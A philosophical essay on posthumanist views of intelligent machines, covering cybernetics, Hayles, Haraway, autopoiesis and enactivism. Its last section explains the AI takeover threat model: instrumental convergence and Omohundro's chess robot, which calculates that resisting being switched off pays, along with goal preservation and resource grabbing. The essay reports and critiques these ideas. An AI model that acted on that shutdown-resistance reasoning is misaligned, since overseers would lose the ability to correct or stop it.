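# Posthumanism on Intelligent Machines: Threat, Tool or Fellow Participant in Life

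## What posthumanism is and how it came to ask about machines

Posthumanism is a family of philosophies that reject the picture of the human being as a self-contained, rational mind that owns its body and ranks above animals, things and machines. The literary theorist Ihab Hassan was using the word by 1977, when he wrote that five hundred years of humanism might be ending in something that "we must helplessly call post-humanism". Posthumanists write about animals, bodies and ecosystems as well as technology. Machines matter to them especially because humanists ranked people first largely for their ability to reason, and a machine that appears to reason challenges that ranking. Posthumanists disagree about whether such a machine is a danger to people, a tool or a partner, and some of their answers fit none of the three.

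The question of how people should relate to machines is older than the word "posthumanism". The French philosopher Gilbert Simondon (1958), in *Du mode d’existence des objets techniques* ("On the Mode of Existence of Technical Objects"), accused his own culture of holding two contradictory attitudes to machines. People treat machines as assemblages of matter that are useful but otherwise meaningless, and they also imagine them as robots with hostile intentions, always on the point of revolt. He observes that an educated person would never credit the figures in a painting with an inner life or a good or bad will, yet will talk of machines that threaten humanity as if they had souls. He argues that because people want to use machines and also prevent a revolt, they speak of putting them at the service of man, and suppose that slaves cannot rebel.

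Simondon replies that the robot does not exist, and that it is no more a machine than a statue is a living being. For him, the most advanced machines are "open" ones, which can take in information from outside and adjust to it. A group of such machines needs a person to interpret them to one another, who works among them like a conductor among players rather than above them like an overseer of slaves. This argument answers the fear of a robot that hates us, but it does not address a machine that does harm without intending anything. It also assumes that the machines need a human interpreter, which was a fair assumption about the machines of 1958.

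### Humanism and its rivals

"Humanism" here means the view that the human is an autonomous, rational individual who ranks above other beings. N. Katherine Hayles, an American literary scholar who also trained in chemistry, brought posthumanism to a wide readership with *How We Became Posthuman* (1999). In it, she takes her version of humanism from the political theorist C. B. Macpherson. In his account of liberal thought since Hobbes and Locke, each person owns himself and his capacities and owes society nothing for them. Because he owns himself, he can sell his labour. Macpherson found this paradoxical, because the self-owner is supposed to come before the market, but market society produced him. STS Italia (2025), a society for science and technology studies, counts Hayles's later work on technical cognition among the theories that Simondon influenced.

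Hayles wants to keep what was valuable in humanism and rethink the rest. She told Damiani (2025), in *When We Became Posthuman*, that a wage labourer was better off than a serf, and that the ideal of self-ownership helped bring about the change. But the same ideal coexisted with slavery and indentured servitude, and only a privileged few enjoyed its freedoms.

Readers mix up three other positions because their names are so alike. Their supporters would respond differently to a machine that reasons better than any person. Humanists would see it as a challenge to the human place at the top, which they believe humans earned through reason.

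- A transhumanist asks how people can get that power for themselves. Transhumanism is the programme of improving or surpassing human beings by technology, and it keeps the humanist ideal of the rational individual while changing the equipment.
- A critical posthumanist asks why reasoning ever settled the ranking, and whom the ranking served. Critical posthumanism is the criticism of humanism and human-centredness by authors such as Hayles, Donna Haraway, Rosi Braidotti, Francesca Ferrando and Stefan Herbrechter. It needs no new technology: for Hayles, a person with no implants at all can already count as posthuman, because what has changed is the idea of what a self is.
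- A speculative posthumanist asks whether we could understand the machine, or judge it, before it existed. The philosopher David Roden, who gave speculative posthumanism its name, thinks that we might not.

### How information came apart from matter

Machines entered this argument through cybernetics, a theory of communication and control meant to apply equally to animals, humans and machines. Its founders developed it at conferences sponsored by the Josiah Macy Foundation in the United States between 1946 and 1953 (Hayles's opening chapter gives 1943 to 1954). The participants included the mathematicians Norbert Wiener and John von Neumann, the engineer Claude Shannon, the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the anthropologists Margaret Mead and Gregory Bateson. Their central idea was the feedback loop, in which a system uses the effects of its last action to correct its next one. A sweating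 body and a steam engine with a governor both regulate themselves this way.

A single theory of nerves and circuits needed a quantity that stayed the same in both. Shannon and Wiener found one by treating information as a choice among possible messages. Hayles illustrates this with a bet on a race of thirty-two horses, in which a client wants to name number 3 to his bookmaker using only yes and no. The bookmaker asks whether the number is in the first sixteen, then the first eight, the first four and the first two. The client's answers leave only 3 and 4, and a fifth question, whether it is 3, settles it. Five answers are enough for any horse, because log₂ 32 = 5. When some messages are likelier than others, the information in a message s of probability p(s) is −log₂ p(s), so a message that the bookmaker expects half the time carries one bit, and one that he expects one time in thirty-two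 carries five. The average for a whole source is −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s).

These formulas deliberately exclude what a message means. "It's raining" is news to someone in a windowless office but would sound like a joke to someone standing in the downpour. If information depended on meaning, its value would change with every listener, and engineers could not design a telephone line around it. At the seventh conference, the British researcher Donald MacKay proposed adding a second kind of information, which indicates how a receiver should interpret a message, and measuring it by the change the message makes in the receiver's mind. Nobody could find a workable way to measure this, and the Shannon–Wiener definition became the standard in the United States. Shannon kept warning colleagues not to apply it too broadly. When a speaker at the eighth conference applied it to communication in groups, Shannon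 replied that he did not see "too close a connection" with his own use of the word.

McCulloch and his young collaborator Walter Pitts supplied the other half, a simplified neuron. It fires only when the signals that excite it exceed the signals that inhibit it by a set threshold. If neurons A and B must both fire before C does, then C's firing represents the proposition "A and B". If either is enough, it represents "A or B". Pitts proved that networks of these neurons can compute anything that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can compute. This made it easy to think of brains as computers and thoughts as information moving through them.

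The psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber, a junior colleague of McCulloch's, wrote to him in November 1947 that a robot might reproduce any number of the nervous system's functions by quite different methods. McCulloch answered that his theory was general enough to fit both robot and man, and conceded that it therefore could not show that both used the same mechanism. Hayles adds that Pitts had proved the theorem only for the simplified neuron. Teuber seems to have been right, since the proof shows what nets of idealised neurons can compute but not whether living brains do anything more than compute.

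### Hayles against Moravec

Four decades later the roboticist Hans Moravec, in his book *Mind Children*, imagined a robot surgeon that takes a human brain apart layer by layer, reads the information in each layer and transfers it to a computer. When the skull is empty, the patient wakes in a machine body and finds his consciousness unchanged. Hayles saw this as a nightmare, and in her book she largely tries to explain how an intelligent man could have believed it possible.

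In her explanation, Shannon and Wiener took information out of its context so that they could measure it, which was sensible for their purpose. People later forgot that this definition had been chosen over other workable definitions, and Moravec then took the theory out of its own context, treating a quantity designed for communication channels as if it were the stuff of a mind. She also argues that human awareness depends on a body that evolution has shaped over a very long time, a past that no computer shares. The "you" who chooses to be copied is, in her view, the old humanist self, a mind that owns its body as property. By promising this self immortality, Moravec's scenario extends humanism, even though it looks like the end of it.

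This is convincing as history but weaker as a refutation of Moravec. *Posthuman Pleasures*, Weiss's review of Hayles's book, gives Moravec's reason for thinking that the patient survives, which is that a person is the pattern and process going on in the head, and the machinery underneath is incidental. Someone who believes this can grant that Shannon's measure ignores meaning and still argue that the copy would produce meanings as the brain did, because it reproduces the brain's working organisation. Hayles mostly responds by asserting that embodiment, once destroyed, cannot be replicated. Her better point is that Moravec's surgeon copies the brain but discards almost everything that the brain evolved to run. It is hard to see why experience would then go on unchanged. This casts doubt on the claim that it would be "exactly as it was", but does not show that the copy would not be conscious.

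Critics often confuse what Hayles describes with what she believes. Early in the book she lists four assumptions that make up the cybernetic "posthuman view". She collected them from many places and offers the list only as suggestive. She herself disagrees with all four.

| The cybernetic "posthuman view" | What Hayles holds |
|---|---|
| Informational pattern counts for more than the material that carries it; having a biological body is an accident of history. | She rejects this. Information cannot exist without something material to carry it, and human being is "first of all embodied being". |
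| Consciousness is a latecomer in evolution and a sideshow that passes for the whole show. | She largely accepts this. People overrate conscious control, and much of what they do arises from processes of which they are unaware. |
| The body is the first prosthesis that we learn to operate, so replacing its parts continues an old process. | She accepts half. Devices can extend bodily awareness, but a body is "the ground of being" and no accessory. |
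| No essential difference separates bodily existence from simulation, or organism from mechanism, so humans can join seamlessly with intelligent machines. | She accepts the partnership and denies that it can be seamless, because the two have different bodies and different histories. |

She is partly responsible for the confusion. In the first chapter, she uses "the posthuman view" to mean the left-hand column, but in the last, the same phrase introduces, with evident approval, the claim that conscious agency was never in control. She also later narrowed her criticism, arguing in *My Mother Was a Computer* that only some versions of the posthuman repeat the old neglect of the body, and that a simple opposition between bodiless information and embodied life is no longer adequate.

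Hayles wanted to replace Moravec's vision with a posthuman that uses information technology, accepts that people die and remembers that they depend on a material world. Her model is navigation on large ships, which the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins studied. He concluded that the knowledge of where a ship is does not sit in any one person's head but is spread across the crew, charts and instruments. When the steering system on one navy vessel failed, the crew fell back on charts and pocket calculators, and by Hutchins's account the group settled into a working method before any member understood it. If thinking has always been spread out like this, Hayles argues, then working alongside intelligent machines continues a very old practice and takes nothing away from people.

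Hayles contrasts this with the view of the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who argued in the 1970s that people must never hand judgement over to computers, however well the programs work. She replies that he assumes conscious control is the essence of being human. He may, but his point was that people would be giving up their ethical responsibilities. The example of Hutchins's ship doesn't address that concern, because a crew can share the work of navigating while it remains unclear who is to blame if the ship runs aground.

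### Haraway's cyborg

Critical posthumanism has a second starting point, which owes much less to the history of engineering. In 1985 Donna Haraway, an American historian of science trained in biology, published "A Manifesto for Cyborgs". A cyborg is a cybernetic organism, part living body and part machine, and Haraway used it as a metaphor for what people in industrial societies had already become. She argued that three boundaries had broken down: between humans and animals, between organisms and machines, and between the physical and the non-physical, the last as devices became smaller and closer to pure signal.

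Haraway acknowledged that cyborgs came from military research and corporate industry, and that they might lead to complete control of the planet. But she thought they might also bring a world in which people no longer feared their kinship with animals and machines. As a socialist feminist, she thought women had little to gain from restoring the old boundaries, because the habit of thought that put mind over matter had also put men over women. The cyborg appealed to her because it has no pure origin to go back to.

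Hayles's history raises a problem for Haraway's cyborg. Engineers could join flesh to electronics in a single system only by supposing that information flows unchanged between the two, and Hayles criticises the idea that information can exist apart from a body. She and Haraway still agree in rejecting the idea of the self-contained individual, and both expect people and machines to keep mixing. Haraway later distanced herself from the word "posthumanism" because enthusiasts for technological enhancement had adopted it.

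### The positions on intelligent machines

Several distinct views grew from these beginnings, and some authors hold more than one of them.

- The fear of a machine takeover is itself a human-centred story. Ferrando and other critical posthumanists take this line, with Simondon as a forerunner.
- Machines may become strangers to us, or our heirs. Roden argues for the possibility of strangers; Moravec looked forward to heirs.
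- Machines are partners in cognition. This is Hayles's view, and her later books extend cognition to every living thing and to some machines.
- Machines take part in a life wider than the human one. Braidotti is the main author here, and Haraway's later work stands close to hers.
- Machines are extensions of living human bodies and have no minds of their own. Many enactivists think so. They hold that a mind is what a living body does to keep itself going, and they build on the theory of autopoiesis, the process by which a cell continually makes itself.

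## Autopoiesis and embodiment as theories of the living mind

The theory of autopoiesis grew out of research on vision. In the 1950s Humberto Maturana, a young Chilean biologist, worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology with the physiologist Jerome Lettvin and with Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, whose simplified model of the neuron had encouraged people to think of the brain as a computer. The four recorded signals from the frog's optic nerve. Within ten years Maturana had given up the idea that a brain works on information from outside. Enactivists and several posthumanists build on the theory he put in its place.

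### What the frog's eye picks out

In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959) showed frogs plain shapes and things that a frog would eat or flee from. Physiologists had tested eyes mostly with small spots of light, and had assumed that an eye measures light at each point and that the optic nerve carries a rough copy of the picture to the brain. Lettvin and his colleagues suspected that the spots were misleading.

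Each frog lay on a cork platform under a moist cloth, where frogs keep still. The experimenters opened a small flap of bone and slid a fine metal electrode into the optic nerve, or into the part of the brain where its fibres end. In front of one eye they placed an aluminium hemisphere 14 inches across. They moved objects over its inner surface with magnets and watched which objects made a fibre fire. Almost all the fibres fell into four groups.

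| Fibres | Width of the area they respond to | What makes them fire |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast detectors | About 2° | A sharp edge that moves into the area; they keep firing after it stops |
| Convexity detectors | A few degrees | A small dark object with a curved boundary, above all one that moves in jerks |
| Moving-edge detectors | About 12° | Any visible edge, but only while it moves |
| Dimming detectors | About 15° | A fall in the light, above all at the centre of the area |

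The convexity detectors impressed the experimenters most. These fibres did not respond when the experimenters waved a colour photograph of flowers and grass in front of the eye, but they fired strongly when a fly-sized object moved across the photograph. When the experimenters fixed the object to the photograph and moved the two together, the fibres again did not respond. The experimenters considered calling them "bug perceivers".

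These findings match how frogs behave. A frog will leap at any small thing that moves like an insect, but it will starve among food that does not move. Lettvin and colleagues concluded that the optic nerve carries the results of four operations on the image rather than a copy of it, so much of the interpretation is done before any signal reaches the brain. They regarded these operations as inborn, a physiological counterpart to Kant's idea that the mind brings its own forms to experience.

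The experiment is less radical than its reputation suggests. The contrast detectors keep firing after an edge stops moving, so the eye alone probably cannot explain why a frog ignores a motionless fly. A fibre that fires when something small and dark moves nearby is also a fairly good guide to insects, and nothing in the result suggests that the frog makes up its world.

Maturana dated his change of mind to work he did after the frog studies. In the introduction to *Autopoiesis and Cognition* (1980), a book he wrote with his former student Francisco Varela, he recalls that the frog studies were still based on the assumption of an objective world, which the animal perceives and then responds to. This assumption became a problem in 1964, when he and his colleagues turned to colour vision in pigeons. Many different arrangements of light produce the same experience of colour, and he could not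 match the activity of the nerve cells to the light. He then tried matching retinal activity to the colours that a subject reports seeing, and by his account this worked.

To do this he had to treat the nervous system as closed. Outside events set off its activity, but its own structure determines what that activity is. He concluded that perception specifies an external reality rather than grasping one, because nothing in the working of the nervous system distinguishes perceiving from hallucinating.

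This conclusion goes far beyond the evidence. If several arrangements of light look the same, the visual system discards some of the differences between them but may still respond to others. And a frog that snaps at a bead on a string gets no meal, whatever its nervous system can or cannot distinguish. Maturana could answer that only an observer sees both the frog and the bead, which is true, but the frog still gets no food. He also changed the question that biologists should ask, and this change has held up better. He asked how an organism comes to have a structure that lets it get by in its surroundings, rather than how it gets information about them.

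### Living things as machines that make themselves

Maturana was also teaching biology to medical students, who kept asking him what living things had never lost since life began. He could list features such as growth, reproduction and heredity, but he could not tell when the list was complete without already knowing what a living thing was. In *A Factory that Makes Itself*, his introduction to an early paper on autopoiesis, the cognitive scientist Beer observes that scientists usually define life by its ingredients or by a list of its characteristic activities. Maturana and Varela instead defined it by how its processes fit together.

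Their definition of an autopoietic machine has three parts, which a single cell illustrates.

- The machine is a network of processes that make, change and destroy components. In a cell, these are the chemical reactions that build proteins and fats and break them down again.
- The components keep the network going. Many of the proteins are enzymes, which drive the reactions, including the reactions that make more enzymes.
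- The components also mark the machine off as a separate thing in the space where they exist. Some of the fats form a membrane that keeps the enzymes close enough together to react. If the membrane goes, the contents drift apart and the reactions stop. If the reactions stop, nothing repairs the membrane.

An autopoietic machine holds its own organisation steady, much as a thermostat holds a temperature steady. Maturana and Varela use "organisation" to mean the relations that make something the kind of thing it is, and "structure" to mean the actual parts and relations present at a given moment. A cell can replace its molecules one after another and remain the same cell, because its organisation stays the same while its structure changes.

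An allopoietic machine makes something other than itself. A car factory makes cars, but other factories make its presses and conveyor belts, and builders put up its walls. Maturana and Varela use the car as their example, since its parts come from processes that have nothing to do with driving. They don't count crystals as autopoietic either, because a crystal's organisation consists in where its parts lie, not in a continuing process that makes them.

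When Maturana and Varela called an animal a machine, they meant that no special life force is at work, and that relations among parts explain a living thing just as they explain a control plant. By their definition, the components of a machine "can be any", so long as they enter into the right relations, and any physical system that is autopoietic is alive, whatever it is made of. They saw no reason why people should not design one, and called it nonsense to fear that life would then lose its wonder. Félix Guattari, the French psychoanalyst and philosopher, later extended autopoiesis to technical machines. Whether a computer program could qualify as autopoietic is still in dispute.

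This resembles the cybernetic habit, which Hayles criticises, of separating a pattern from its material. But the pattern Maturana and Varela describe is one of physical production, so even if Moravec's surgeon recorded everything about a cell's organisation, the record would not produce any membrane.

They also removed purpose from biology. People say that a machine is for something because this helps a listener imagine it, but the purpose is part of the description, not the machine. In their view, a cell has no purpose either and only continues or fails to continue. Enactivists later found this account too bare to support a theory of mind.

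### A cell on a grid

Varela, Maturana and Ricardo Uribe first published the theory in English in 1974, with a computer model simple enough to follow by hand. The model is a flat grid of squares. Most squares hold a particle of substrate, the raw material, and at least one holds a catalyst. The particles move at random, and three reactions can occur.

- Production: two substrate particles next to a catalyst turn into one link and leave an empty square behind. The catalyst stays as it was (catalyst + 2 substrate → catalyst + link).
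- Bonding: a link can join up with two others at most. Links therefore form chains, and a chain can close into a ring.
- Decay: any link may fall apart into the substrate that it came from (link → 2 substrate).

Substrate can pass through a chain, but catalysts and links cannot. Suppose a ring has closed around a catalyst. Substrate drifts in, and the catalyst turns it into new links, which are trapped inside. Eventually a link in the ring decays and leaves a gap. If one of the loose links drifts into the gap before the catalyst drifts out, it bonds to the two broken ends and closes the ring again.

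The catalyst keeps making the links that maintain the ring, and the ring keeps the catalyst in place. *Enaction-Based Artificial Intelligence* (De Loor, Manac'h and Tisseau, 2009) uses the same circular arrangement to explain the basic principle of such models.

For more than twenty years, readers could not have reproduced this result from the published rules. McMullin (1997) went through the 1974 procedure to program it again and reported significant discrepancies between it and the results published with it. McMullin and Varela (1997) then found that the original description had left out a rule the model depends on, which they call chain-based bond inhibition. They recovered the rule only by studying unpublished source code from an early version.

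The missing rule prevents loose links near a chain from bonding with each other. Without it, the links inside the ring clump together and cannot move to a gap. When McMullin and Varela restored the rule, they got self-producing cells that formed spontaneously and persisted.

So the original claim was sound, although the published rules did not support it. The episode is still a reason not to read too much into the three-part definition, because whether the ring could repair itself depended on a detail of the artificial chemistry that the definition does not include. The model also differs from a cell, which makes its own enzymes. None of the model's reactions makes a catalyst, so it produces its own boundary but not everything inside it.

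### How closed is a living thing?

Maturana and Varela write that autopoietic machines have no inputs or outputs. Outside events disturb the machine, and it changes in ways that keep its organisation intact. "Input" and "output" are labels an observer may apply by pairing the disturbances with the changes.

In *Symbiosis From Bacteria to AI with N. Katherine Hayles* (2025), an interview on the podcast The Good Robot, Hayles calls this position informational closure and objects that it rejects causation. On this view, a passing fly never causes anything in a frog's brain; it only triggers what the brain was already disposed to do. Hayles thinks this makes its supporters' explanations needlessly convoluted.

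She prefers a revision by Niklas Luhmann, a German sociologist who applied autopoiesis to social systems such as law. By her account, he replaced informational closure with operational closure. A system can take in any amount of information from outside, but it processes that information only by its own rules and categories, because the far more complex world outside would otherwise overwhelm it. In her example, a doctor listens to a patient's report, which comes from outside, and sorts it into medical categories such as anaemia or a heart problem. Very occasionally a case fits none of them, and the doctor begins to suspect that medicine needs a new category.

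The term "operational closure" has another meaning, which can confuse readers. Varela (1988), in *Structural coupling and the origin of meaning in a simple cellular automation*, used it for a network that organises itself. Enactivists follow him, using it for a set of processes that depend on one another in a loop and so regenerate each other.

Hayles's version fits the frog better. Light enters the eye and makes a real difference there, and the eye processes it by four operations of its own. But her version also fits a coin-sorting machine, which takes things in from outside and handles them by its own categories, and nobody thinks that it is alive. Luhmann could accept this, since courts and hospitals have no membranes either. An account of what is special about living things also needs self-production.

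One objection to autopoiesis is that it makes organisms sound too self-sufficient. Haraway prefers to speak of "sympoiesis", or making-together.

Maturana and Varela recognized that cells are materially open. Their diagram of a cell has arrows crossing the boundary, and the caption mentions "the necessary material openness of the system", but they paid those arrows little attention. In their theory, food, rivals and partners are all disturbances for which the organism must compensate.

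De Loor and colleagues find a similar neglect among programmers who apply these ideas, refining an artificial organism with little thought for how its surroundings change. Real organisms alter their surroundings and then have to live with the changes, as walkers do when they wear a path across a field. So the objection is a fair complaint about emphasis, but it does not show that the definition is wrong.

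Other posthumanists are more comfortable with the theory. Ferrando's *The Posthuman* uses it to support perspectivism, the view that all knowledge comes from an embodied position and that the human position has no special authority. Stendera (2022) reports in *Beyond Disintegration* that Cary Wolfe values autopoietic systems because they are both open and closed, and because the same description applies on both sides of old divisions such as the biological and the mechanical. Hayles defends the individual. She told The Good Robot that some evidence suggests gut bacteria affect people's decisions, but that this does not mean the boundary between a person and everything else disappears. She said that porpoises, parrots and weasels all act as individuals, and that she does not see how anyone could explain evolution without recognizing this.

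### From an animal's world to a living mind

The frog's world consists of moving specks, edges and shadows, and the frog does not recognise a still fly as food. Jakob von Uexküll, a Baltic German biologist of the early twentieth century, had already called this kind of world an umwelt, the world as it exists for one kind of creature, given its senses and abilities. His best-known example is the tick. It waits on a twig until it smells butyric acid from a mammal's skin, then lets go. If it lands on something warm, it looks for a patch without much hair and bores in. The tick's world contains little more than these signs, although the woods around it are full of colours and sounds.

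One can accept the idea of an umwelt without accepting Maturana's view that perception specifies its own reality. The butyric acid that a tick senses is really there, and so is the mammal that gives it off. The tick's body determines which parts of its surroundings can matter to it, and how.

Varela, the philosopher Evan Thompson and the psychologist Eleanor Rosch developed these ideas into a theory of mind in *The Embodied Mind* (1991), the founding book of enactivism. Stendera explains that they opposed computational theorists, who held that thinking is manipulating symbols according to rules, and that the details of a thinker's body make no essential difference to what the symbols represent. Enactivists hold that a mind is what a living body does to maintain itself in its surroundings.

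The book shifted attention from autopoiesis to autonomy, a broader concept whose most basic case is self-production. It argued that perception and action form a loop, in which an animal moves in response to what it perceives and its movements affect what it perceives next. It described cognition as a history of "structural coupling", in which the organism brings forth a world of significance as it and its surroundings repeatedly affect one another.

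Varela illustrates this with very simple cells, each of which exchanges signals with its two neighbours. In *The Embodied Mind*, a ring of these cells drifts through a soup of random ones and zeros, and each cell takes on the value of any digit it touches. Under one rule, a single encounter changes the pattern of the whole ring, while two in a row at the same spot leave it unchanged. The ring responds to odd numbers of encounters and not to even ones, although nobody built a counter into it. Varela concludes that a history of coupling inevitably brings forth a world of significance.

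The example shows how a system's own working can determine which outside events affect it. But the ring is no better off in one pattern than in another, so the example does not show that any of these events matter to it, and "significance" is too strong a word.

Living things treat their surroundings as good or bad for themselves. Enactivists call this sense-making, and the ring lacks it. The usual example is a bacterium swimming towards sugar. A chemist can describe the sugar without mentioning bacteria, but it is food only because an organism needs it. In the same way, according to Stendera, parts of the physical world become poisons, tools, obstacles or threats only in relation to what some creature needs and can do.

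### Why staying alive is not enough

In 2005 the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo argued that autopoiesis could not support this account of sense-making. A network either continues to produce itself or falls apart, so a cell on the verge of starving meets the definition of autopoiesis as fully as a well-fed one. The definition therefore separates only life from death, whereas a creature that makes sense of its surroundings must be able to tell better from worse while it is still alive.

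The 1974 model illustrates his point. When a gap opens in the ring, a loose link may or may not drift into it. The catalyst does not speed up as the damage gets worse, and the rules stay the same when the ring is close to breaking up, so whether the ring survives depends on random movement.

Di Paolo's remedy is adaptivity. An adaptive system detects whether it is heading towards the limits of what it can survive, and changes course before it reaches them. Two living bacteria might be in water where the sugar is running out. One floats wherever the current takes it, while the other detects that the sugar is thinning and swims back the way it came. Both are autopoietic, but only the swimmer treats its situation as getting worse.

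Adaptivity alone is not enough either. A thermostat detects that a room is getting colder and turns on the heating, but the homeowner chose the temperature, and the thermostat stays intact whether the room is cold or warm. A sense-making system must therefore produce itself, so that it has something to lose, and regulate its behavior in light of that possible loss.

Enactivists call this exposure to loss precariousness. Unlike a stone, which persists if nobody touches it, a living thing falls apart unless it keeps working, and it can always fail. Stendera quotes the cognitive scientist Tom Froese's slogan that "life is precious because it is precarious".

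A system that meets all these conditions may still feel nothing. Di Paolo gives a good reason to say that the difference between better and worse exists for the organism and not only for an observer, since the organism acts on it, but this does not show that anything is pleasant or painful to a bacterium. It is also hard to see how survival could explain everything people care about. A hunger striker understands her surroundings well while working against her own metabolism. Enactivists can answer that a person also maintains habits, relationships and a social identity, which are precarious too. But the more they broaden the concept of autonomy to cover such cases, the less they can insist that a mind needs a body that makes itself. They disagree about how much of the theory should rest on autopoiesis when it is applied to human beings.

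The theory also implies an awkward limit for transhumanists. A living system must keep changing to survive, but a change that breaks its organisation kills it, and the distinction between organisation and structure does not establish where that limit lies for a human being. A torch that turns distance into sound or touch for someone with poor sight seems to change only structure, but more drastic alterations are harder to classify. Stendera asks what would happen to minds like ours if technology greatly reduced or removed their precariousness. The enactivist account would still apply to people who lived longer, provided that their bodies could still fail. On a strict reading of the theory, however, nothing could be good or bad for a body that could not fail, because it would have nothing to lose.

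## The fear of a machine takeover and the posthumanist answer

Enactivists hold that nothing can be good or bad for a body that has nothing to lose. People who fear a machine takeover explain self-preservation without assuming that a machine values its own existence. On their account, it needs only a goal and enough foresight to see that it will make more progress toward that goal if it keeps running.

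The fear reached a wide public in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in the training of AI systems. The letter warned of "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". Two months later the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, stated the fear in its strongest form in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

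### The case for expecting a takeover

The argument has four premises.

1. Almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal.
2. Almost any final goal gives a capable agent reason to keep running, to keep its goal unchanged and to gain resources. This is instrumental convergence.
3. Nobody knows how to give a very capable machine exactly the goal that its makers intend.
4. Once a machine is far more capable than people, they cannot correct it or switch it off if it has reason to stop them.

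If all four are true, a company that builds such a machine will probably lose control of it, and people may die even though nobody wished them harm.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) sets out the "orthogonality thesis", the claim that intelligence can go with any goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. A machine with a great deal of this skill might have no final goal except to count the grains of sand on Boracay, and he thinks such a machine would be easier to build than one with human values. Some people reply that a sufficiently intelligent mind would discover what is right and act on it. Bostrom answers that even if moral facts move everyone who fully understands them, a machine could plan superbly and still lack whatever it takes to understand them. That seems right, but it shows only that a strange goal is possible, not how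 likely one is in a machine that people have trained on human writing for human purposes.

The American computer scientist Steve Omohundro used a chess robot to show why goals are hard to specify. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a 2008 lecture, the robot counts its wins in an internal register. If its designer tells it to make that number as large as possible, it has a reason to raise the number without playing any chess. Omohundro thought designers could avoid this by defining the goal in terms of what should happen in the world. Nate Soares is much less hopeful. In the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Why Building Superintelligence Means Human Extinction (with Nate Soares)* (2025), he describes current systems as "grown not crafted". Developers adjust the numbers in a network until its outputs score well, but nobody writes the goal in, so a network can score well for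 reasons its developers never intended.

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that loss of control is the default outcome of building superhuman AI, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025). Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that people would get no second try, and he wants an international ban on research towards such machines. He also said that if machines use the world's resources for their own ends and do not care about us at all, "we tend to die as a side effect". He does not expect a war of conquest. In his post *But why would the AI kill us?*, he quotes Yudkowsky's remark that the AI neither hates nor loves you, but "you are made of atoms which it can use for something else". He also points out that the biosphere contains a lot of energy, which is why animals eat plants and one another.

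Kraus (2025) reviewed the book for the website Lawfare in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. As the title indicates, he thinks the case depends on questions that nobody has yet resolved.

### A chess robot and its off switch

Omohundro (2008) first set out the second premise in *The Basic AI Drives*, arguing that a harmless goal does not make a harmless machine. Eight years later, in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) reduced the point about survival to a sentence he says his nine-year-old nephew could explain to his friends. His example is a machine whose goal is to play good chess, which should try to stop people from turning it off because it can't play chess when it is off.

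Suppose the robot expects to play *N* more games if it stays on and none if someone switches it off. If resisting would raise its chance of staying on by *q* but take *c* games' worth of effort, then by its own count it gains by resisting whenever *qN* > *c*. With 10,000 games ahead of it, raising that chance by even one percentage point is worth up to a hundred games of effort. The robot can reach this result without valuing survival for its own sake or power over anyone.

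The same reasoning applies to an agent's goal. Omohundro imagines a book-loving agent that an arsonist persuades to burn books. By the agent's current values, that change would be a disaster, so the agent has reason to prevent it. Bostrom thinks that for software, preserving the goal matters more than survival. A program that can copy itself has little reason to protect any particular copy, as long as something with the same goal carries on.

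People find it hardest to believe that a machine with a modest goal would try to gain more resources. Bostrom's example is a machine whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use more resources to check that there are 32 and that each meets the specification, then to check again. Each check adds less certainty than the one before. But if checking sacrifices nothing the machine values, and no other action would serve its goals better, it never has a reason to stop.

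Instrumental convergence does not assume a wish to dominate, although some of its supporters' language suggests one. Omohundro said that his robot would behave "like a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess", and he called the tendencies "drives". Bostrom objects to that word because it implies an inner urge that the machine might feel and resist. He observes that most people have good reason to file their tax returns, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

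The argument does make other assumptions, and a critic of the fear would do best to start with them. The machine must plan some way into the future. Its goal must also give too little weight to whatever people lose when it resists them. Omohundro allows for this condition when he describes the drives as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". Finally, the machine must be able to gain resources easily. Bostrom accepts that an agent without the right technology, or one among equally powerful rivals, may not find this worthwhile.

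### Us and them

Francesca Ferrando, a philosopher at New York University, calls the takeover scenario an anthropocentric fairy tale in *Кто боится искусственного интеллекта?* ("Who Is Afraid of Artificial Intelligence?", 2025), the Russian translation of a 2022 essay. She makes much the same argument in *The Art of Being Posthuman* (2023). In the fairy tale, "we" humans are about to lose our rule over the planet to machines that pretend to serve us while secretly stealing it. She thinks the story depends on a sharp division between humans and machines, which she groups with older divisions between culture and nature, man and woman, white and black, and West and East. In her view, people built these oppositions to justify the rule of some over others, and a new one will serve the same purpose unless we dismantle it.

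This describes the popular story well, and it also fits the Future of Life Institute's phrase "replace us". But showing where a fear came from does not show that it is false. It weakens a fear that has no other basis, such as one picked up entirely from films about robot uprisings. The chess robot argument is different. Anyone can check its reasoning without having seen the films, and none of its four premises requires a deep division between humans and machines. They would apply equally to a digital copy of a human mind whose goals had gone wrong.

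Ferrando's opponents share part of her criticism. Bostrom quotes Yudkowsky on old science-fiction magazine covers that showed giant insects carrying off women in torn dresses. The artists apparently never asked why an insect would find a woman attractive. Bostrom uses the covers to warn against expecting human passions in a machine. Ferrando agrees with him on this, as does Simondon, who thought the hostile robot a fantasy. They disagree about how much of the fear of a takeover remains once machines are no longer assumed to hate humans.

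Omohundro argues that intelligent systems will come to behave like the rational agents of economic theory, with consistent preferences and a single measure of what they value. An agent without consistent preferences can lose out by its own standards. If you prefer Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, you will drive in circles and never be any better off. A posthumanist could reply that this rational agent closely resembles the self-owning individual whom Hayles traced to liberal thought, so Omohundro may fear a humanist self that he has attributed to the machine.

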